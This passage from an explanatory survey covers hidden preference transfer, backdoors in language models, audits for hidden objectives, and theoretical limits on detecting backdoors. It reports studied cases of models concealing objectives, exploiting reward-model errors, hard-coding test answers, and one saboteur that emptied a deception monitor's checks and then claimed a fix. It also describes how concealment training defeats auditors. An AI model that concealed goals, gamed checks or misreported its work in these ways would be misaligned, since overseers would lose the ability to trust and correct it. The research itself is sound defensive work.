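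Preferences pass between different models far more easily through ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained student models on short answers to everyday instructions, written by a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured a certain politician, religion or country. Before training, they removed every reference to the favourite they could find. When the favourite was Ronald Reagan, a Qwen student named him in 96% of answers to questions about favourites, a Llama student in 74% and a Gemma 4 student in 6%. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers never named him. The result depended on the share of the favouring teacher's answers in the data, not their number, unlike the gibberish backdoor that needed about 250 documents.

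This may not be the same phenomenon as the transfer through numbers. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and language models could often identify. The answers that a filter had removed as too pro-British included a party checklist that listed "bin liners". Subtler cues of that kind could have got through the filter, and models from different families would read them similarly because they learned from similar text.

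A teacher model can pass on a preference even through close paraphrases when the student is the same model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 nano. The teacher passed on two of five animal preferences strongly, two weakly and one not at all.

### Backdoors and cheating

Most of these experiments test harmless preferences, and more complicated traits are harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted teacher model could not pass on the belief that AI is superior to humans, and that even simple preferences were meaningfully passed on in only one of four models.

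Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original team, had more success with a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its three students trained only on number sequences, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%) and never on prompts with male names or no names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which hold more information than the numbers it wrote. A student trained on the written numbers without the probabilities needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

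In another experiment, researchers steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess game that a model can win only by cheating. Students trained on the teacher's numbers and probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency.

### Checking the data and the trained model

Reading the examples one at a time cannot show that a dataset like these is free of hidden preferences. No single list of numbers mentions an owl. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher with a preference for pandas from those of a neutral one, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Draganov and colleagues tried word counts and a language model told exactly what to look for. These flagged less than 6% of the examples in each dataset, similar to what the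 basic versions flagged in clean data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, as they had on poisoned code in 2020.

Statistics for a whole dataset may reveal more. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping the overall frequency of each number the same. In three Pythia models the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer, but in OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%. Someone with a neutral version of the teacher might detect a preference by comparing how often each version produces each number, but in some models something other than frequency must carry most of the signal.

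The same clean-looking dataset can also be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, as the difference between 3% and 87% shows, so a developer has to test the trained model as well. The simplest test is to ask the model directly about its preferences. Direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of the Reagan-loving models and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, but they were much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger. Results also depend on the system prompt and the type of question. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, and 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. Some of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the animal their teacher preferred when answering everyday questions.

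A tester who does not know what to ask about could look at the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes identifying the trait from a student's LoRA adapter alone, by comparing it with directions that stand for words. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use several students. The suspected teacher writes datasets for different tasks, and each one trains a fresh copy of the base model. The skills that the copies learn should vary from task to task, while a hidden preference should change all of them in about the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in weights and $S$ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the changes, the suspicious direction is

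$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose that three copies change by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the preference and by 8, 2 and 5 along a skill. The average change is 1 along the preference and 5 along the skill, so the skill has the larger average. The variances are 0.02 and 6, and the covariance is zero. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the preference and 0.83 for the skill.

The tester then exaggerates the change along $\hat u$ and checks which new topics appear in the model's output. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered animal preferences without prior information about what they were, and removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, and it could miss a preference that affects some tasks much more than others.

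It also requires varied data from a single teacher. A developer who bought one dataset may not be able to get more from the same teacher, but can still ask which model wrote it. If that model has the same base model as the one being trained, even lists of numbers may pass on its preferences.

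## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Asking a model about its preferences is of little use if it has been trained to deny them. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues across many situations and does not disclose when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find one. They trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it, and three of the teams identified the hidden objective.

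### A model that pleases a flawed grader

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them by giving answers that score well but that people do not want.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors and trained their model on documents that presented them as established findings. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish, and to Python variable names in a style programmers seldom use. The documents also claimed that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to these errors, which gave the model an incentive not to reveal them.

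According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the original researchers next fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited the errors, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit and teach the model to hide it. They held five errors out of this stage, so the model had read about those five but never practised exploiting them. If it exploited them anyway, it must have learned something more general than a list of separate habits.

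The replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed this test. It exploited the held-out errors more often after training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A version fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers generalised less well.

Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who took part in the audit, described a further test to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. An auditor told the model about a made-up discovery that AIs love giving financial advice, then asked it about volcanoes. The model sometimes gave financial advice in response.

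This result makes it less clear what the objective was. The invented discovery did not mention reward models, so the model may have learned to do whatever it reads that AI models do, and Bricken describes it in similar terms. The held-out errors cannot show whether this is so, because the documents said both that reward models favour these behaviours and that AI models show them. A better test would be to describe an error that reward models make but that AI models are known not to exploit.

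### Four teams and four methods

Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Bricken says that the auditors had three days and that one of the two teams specialising in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, won in 90 minutes. Because only one team was limited to the API, its failure could reflect differences in skill rather than access. However, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that query access was also not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models in another auditing game.

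One successful method was to search the training data by meaning. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a savoury recipe could search for passages about AI and chocolate and find articles about the supposed errors of reward models. The test was easier than many real audits would be, because Marks and colleagues had created the objective with documents that spelled it out. If a model picked up a similar goal through reinforcement learning alone, its training data might contain no such documents.

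The interpretability teams used sparse autoencoders. Bricken describes checking which features were most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. A feature for the reward-model errors stood out. These autoencoders also had an advantage because their training had included the invented documents.

The replication used an off-the-shelf autoencoder without that advantage and still found a relevant feature. The feature was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added a pointless decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who did not know the objective could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run a blind test and are unsure whether the feature would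 have helped.

Behavioural probing means talking to the model and looking for oddities. In one conversation with the replicated model, the tester asked it to explain something and then criticise its own answer. It explained photosynthesis, gave an efficiency figure as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28, and recommended two documentaries. When the tester asked about these habits, a version from before the concealment training attributed them to errors in reward models. The final version said that odds were a helpful way to express probabilities. A tester could still have collected such oddities, but the final version no longer explained what connected them.

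The last method gets the model to answer in a different role. The model had been trained to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, so auditors made it write the user's next message instead. "Sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans," Marks told VentureBeat. Microsoft's backdoor scanner later used nearly the same method to extract poisoned training examples. In another version, auditors give the model an unfinished text about an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes and let it complete the sentence that explains why.

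In the original model, 1.2% of the simulated user messages and 11.4% of the completed texts revealed something about the errors. Low rates like these can be enough, because sampling is cheap. If each sample reveals the secret with probability $p$, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one revelation is

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

or about 250 simulated messages and 25 completions. Somebody would still have to recognise the revealing ones. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after the concealment training, although that training had not used either method. Changing roles may therefore fail against a model whose developer, or attacker, has trained it more thoroughly to keep its secret.

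### Automated auditors

A human team can take such a test only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another process combine the findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

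That is less of an improvement than it sounds, because four independent runs would include at least one correct answer about 43% of the time ($1-0.87^4\approx0.43$). With many runs, the combining process must often have had a correct answer available and failed to select it. The researchers had also used the same test while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

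Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to find those behaviours among many suspicious transcripts.

### AuditBench

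The 2025 test involved only one model with one objective. AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another responds to Anthropic's researchers only with praise but treats everyone else normally. A third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers needed to pass the tests.

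The researchers made four versions of each model, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted the behaviour either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder form of this training used conversations with the disclosures edited out. The stricter form also penalised the original disclosures, and it worked better.

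The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
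| Forcing the first words of the answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Automatic prompts" means that a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Petri is an Anthropic tool that tests a model in long conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores and summarises the model's behaviour.

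How a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stricter kind. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Much of the best overall tool's lead came from the document-trained models, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. That makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them when given raw text to complete.

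Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They could still make a large difference for particular models, such as a document-trained one that opposes AI regulation only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards government and regulation. With each of two automatic-prompt tools, it found the behavior in 15. No activation tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent made that model write user messages, the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the right answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

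### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also tested the tools separately by checking whether their output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test barely helped the agent, and the researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could force the model's first words, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Automatic prompts helped largely because the agent didn't have to decide whether to use a tool or what text to give the model.

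Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They got better at finding a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) and worse at finding one that withholds information to protect animals (37, down from 60). Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it made models report faults they did not have.

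In other runs the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was hard-coding answers. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

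The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model even when they ran the tests, so the success rates are better evidence of which tools are useful than of what the best auditor could achieve in late 2026. Better agents might not help with the hardest group, though, because the tools may have produced little evidence there.

### Audits before release

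Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals, flattery and other problems before releasing it in 2025. Anthropic's automated agents contributed some of the published findings. The company has since audited later models in the same way. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported a blind test of that procedure.

They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, using records of the company's real internal use, and added two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI output for signs of deception, one saboteur stopped the crashes by making the checks return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours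 to identify the saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its overall report omitted those conversations, and its average scores for the two models looked no worse than those for the harmless ones. He found the evidence by reading the individual conversations that had scored highest.

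The saboteurs had not learned to hide, so this was a test of the easiest case. But the harmless versions misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the averages alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert backdoors, but nobody tried this prompt during the test.

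Developers can also look for bad behaviour that nobody planted. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on leading models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, to search for cases where the models acted against their users' or developers' wishes. Such a search can find real faults, but researchers still need planted ones to measure a detection rate, because otherwise they don't know how many faults there were to find.

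### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

The main objection to these tests, raised by Anthropic's own researchers, is that auditors may do well on planted objectives and badly on ones that arise by themselves. This resembles the objection about probes and sleeper agents. A goal that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely through the model than the readable traces Minder and colleagues found, and be harder to detect.

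AuditBench supports the objection, since the same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find in one group of models as in another. If how a behaviour is planted matters that much, the difference between planted and natural objectives could matter too. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues conclude that a tool should be shown to work on models made in several ways, because nobody knows which method comes closest to a real case.

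In the first version of AuditBench, some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to faulty examples in the stricter secrecy training, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The rate of invented replies in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of planted models and found that many had lost general ability or wrote unnatural reasoning. In one collection of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail on a damaged test model but succeed on an undamaged one. In some models trained on documents, however, the behaviour was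 easier to find because activations on unrelated text revealed it. These results suggest that tests on planted models can make auditing look harder than it is as well as easier, although the usual objection is that they make it look too easy.

Their remedy is to move a trained model part of the way back towards the original:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The planted behaviour and the damage are both strongest at $q=1$ and disappear at $q=0$. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and most of the original model's abilities. Wang and colleagues list both the 2025 model and AuditBench among those whose makers checked only the planted behaviour. That is slightly unfair to AuditBench, whose researchers also tested how well three of the retrained models followed instructions. The three kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance.

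Another reply is to let the bad behaviour develop as it plausibly would in practice. The post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model and a real one go wrong through similar training, their internal representations should be roughly similar. In a study that CyberScoop reported in November 2025, Anthropic and others taught a model to cheat on coding exercises, and it became dishonest in other areas too. Nobody had deliberately trained it to be dishonest in those areas, so it is a better stand-in for a naturally faulty model than one trained on documents about its own bad character. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* (2026), Anthropic says that standard safety evaluations still detect such behaviour, but that this could change as models become more capable.

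These replies make the test cases more realistic but don't show that they are realistic enough. The objection casts more doubt on successful audits than on failed ones. The team with only query access failed to find an objective that affected much of the model's behaviour, and there is little reason to expect such a team to do better against a subtler goal.

### When an audit finds nothing

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors search a model for hidden goals and find none, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on how often they would have found one. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, $d$ the auditor's detection rate, and $f$ the rate at which the auditor wrongly flags clean models. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability is

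$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table assumes that $p$ is 10% and $f$ is zero.

| Audit | Detection rate | Probability of a hidden objective after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One automated agent, 2025 model | 13% | 8.8% |
| Many agents combined, 2025 model | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench, hardest group, average tool | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| AuditBench, all models, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
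| AuditBench, easiest group, best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |

Most of these audits would reduce the probability by less than half. The 10% starting figure is only an example, but the proportional reduction would be about the same with a lower one.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. The AuditBench agent started from the premise that each model had a planted behaviour, and it always made ten guesses. Since the benchmark has no clean models, it measures how often an agent identifies a behaviour that is known to be there. The 2025 teams also knew that something was wrong. An auditor checking a new model before release has to decide whether there is anything to find, and might stop looking sooner.

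The test with saboteurs included only two clean models. Finding all three saboteurs is also weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an auditor that detects 37% of saboteurs would find all three about 5% of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$).

Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate suggests. If the AuditBench agent had a 35.5% chance of success on every model, ten runs would all fail only about 1% of the time. But its chances varied widely between models. With chat alone, it succeeded in one of 16 runs on the document-trained model that opposed AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. At that rate, ten runs would all fail about half the time. Trying a different kind of tool would be a better use of effort, since several other tools found the same behaviour in most of their runs.

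## Whether any test can guarantee a clean model

A model that passes an audit may still have a hidden flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no practical test can rule out a backdoor, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Other theorists have shown that a user can sometimes block or remove a backdoor without such a test.

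### The undetectability theorem

Suppose that a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make tiny changes to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, and the model will approve it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives nearly the same results on backdoored models as on honestly trained ones:

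$$\big|\Pr[D(h_{\text{backdoored}})=1]-\Pr[D(h_{\text{honest}})=1]\big|\approx 0$$

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Full access | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard |
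| Full access | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

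A tester with only query access cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. A tester who has the weights might discover that the model has a backdoor but still could not find a working trigger, so trigger reconstruction would fail on such a model.

The full-access result is stronger because it holds even when the tester can examine the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But it covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of cosine units with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof works only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Language models have many layers, and training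 changes all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to language models in 2024, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), but they relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. However, a user who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it had learned nothing.

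### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise the trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A trigger $x^*$ is then a random draw from $\mathcal D$. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

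$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big(f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which. The trigger must be chosen at random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender could do no better than guess.

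The defender's chances depend on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above $t$" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but no such rule gives 3 the label 1 and 8 the label 0. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

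$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender takes a small random sample of the function's answers and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. They repeat this with new samples, take a majority vote, and raise an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. Suppose that the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one input in 10,000. A sample of 2,000 inputs has about an 18% chance of containing a changed one. A known learning method predicts the next answer from that many examples with an error rate of at most 0.5%. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

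This works because, in a simple class, a function's answers to other inputs largely determine its answer to any one input. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so an attacker can change one answer without disturbing the rest. With a VC dimension of 10 billion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 10 billion.

The general strategy also takes exponential time. It becomes efficient if the class is efficiently learnable, which means an algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class in polynomial time. Defence can also be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many steps the tree took to reach its answer, because a rare exception has to be deep in the tree. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general circuits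 of polynomial size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large enough neural networks can compute any such circuit, so the same result rules out an efficient defence that works for all neural networks.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for models that behave well only during training. They considered learning-based defences unsatisfying for that purpose, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They had more hope for methods like the decision-tree check, which examines how the function computed its answer.

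### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences remove backdoors without detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program does addition and subtraction modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, including 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for three other calculations instead:

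$$20+57=77,\qquad 30-57\equiv73,\qquad 77+73\equiv50\pmod{100}$$

The three answers are all right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result, without learning which inputs were faulty.

A similar method works for a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The user queries the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates to that input, and takes the median of several attempts. An attacker gains nothing by changing the model's answer to that one input, because the user never queries it. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables, $n$. However, it reduces accuracy. It guarantees answers within $\delta$ of a clean model's only if the original model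 is usually accurate to within $\delta/20n$, which is $\delta/2{,}000$ for 100 variables.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found similar methods for polynomials, and a method that produces an entire clean model for another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees. These methods need only query access and work even on undetectable backdoors. The proofs make assumptions about the true answers, which the attacker does not control, but not about how the attacker built the model. The methods do not yet apply to language models because nobody has a comparably simple description of the right answers to a chatbot's prompts. Further training removes some language-model backdoors, but it has no such guarantee.

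### Outvoting the poisoned data

A developer worried about poisoned data can limit how much any one training example affects the model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into $k$ parts, train a separate classifier on each, and combine their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example affects only one classifier.

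Suppose that 1,000 classifiers vote 600 to 400. In the worst case, each poisoned example changes one vote from the winner to the runner-up and so reduces the lead by two. After 99 poisoned examples the vote is 501 to 499, and after 100 it is tied. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe against

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

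added or removed examples, or one fewer if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

The table shows how many added or removed images the method could tolerate while still guaranteeing a correct answer for at least half of the test images.

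| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
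| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More classifiers allow a larger winning margin, but each has less data to learn from. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier trained on about 50 images and was right only 23% of the time. Most of this loss in accuracy may be unavoidable. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

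Using this method for a large language model would mean replacing it with many much smaller ones. Splitting a trillion training tokens into 1,000 parts leaves a billion for each model, enough for only 50 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A unanimous vote would be safe against about 500 poisoned documents, more than the 250 used to train models to write gibberish, but the user would have to run all 1,000 models to produce each token.

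Voting is also harder when models generate text, because they can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the vote, and changing one token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish between guaranteeing that the text stays exactly the same and guaranteeing that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

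The researchers tested the second guarantee on a model with 1 billion parameters that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of the model. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

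Guaranteeing the exact text was much harder. In tests with 20 models trained on human preferences, the best method guaranteed about the first eight tokens when one training example was poisoned, but only about one token when nine were. Voting did better in practice than these guarantees. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, it cut the success rate of one attack from 48.9% to 5.7%.

Both tests protect only against poisoned fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote.

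Another way to reduce the computation is to use fewer models and examine each more closely. The usual guarantee assumes that one poisoned example can change any model's vote, although changing a vote may take many. LabelCert, a 2025 method, calculates exactly how many changed labels a network can withstand, but works only with a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made such calculations fast enough for standard image datasets. On CIFAR-10, 10 networks could then withstand 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 networks under the usual assumption. That result covers only changed labels, and the exact method applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, so it is far from a guarantee for a language model.

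### Why scanners can still work

The undetectability theorem proves that an attacker can build some models that every efficient test will miss. It does not prove that ordinary fine-tuning produces such models. Fine-tuning often leaves traces, which is how Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its test. That result is consistent with the theorem and does not show that the scanner would catch a backdoor built to be undetectable.

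Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that some poisoning attacks cannot have the protection of cryptography. Suppose that the attacker's only way to teach a model the trigger rule is through labelled examples $S$. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the target behaviour on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is itself a classifier that has learned to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the training and get a similar classifier. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, the attacker cannot teach it to the model either.

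Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger rule depended on the number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recognised it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When a more complicated rule used secret multipliers for all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than chance on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

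However, an auditor usually has no examples of the trigger. When Kaneko used trigger inversion to find examples, the defender, who knew the target response, could reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The proof also assumes that the attacker did not optimise the training inputs to hide the rule, edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers. It is therefore more reassuring for a company that trains its own model on public data than for someone who downloads a stranger's model.

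Attackers can also train a model to hide its backdoor from particular detectors, but another kind of detector may still work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports detecting inputs that contain the trigger almost perfectly in a language model built to evade methods that examine activations.

A customer who pays for training could also demand proof that the company followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the customer would have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because a company could plant the full-access backdoors they describe by tampering with those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach works best when the company provides only computing power, and is much harder to apply when the customer relies on the company's expertise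 to design the training.
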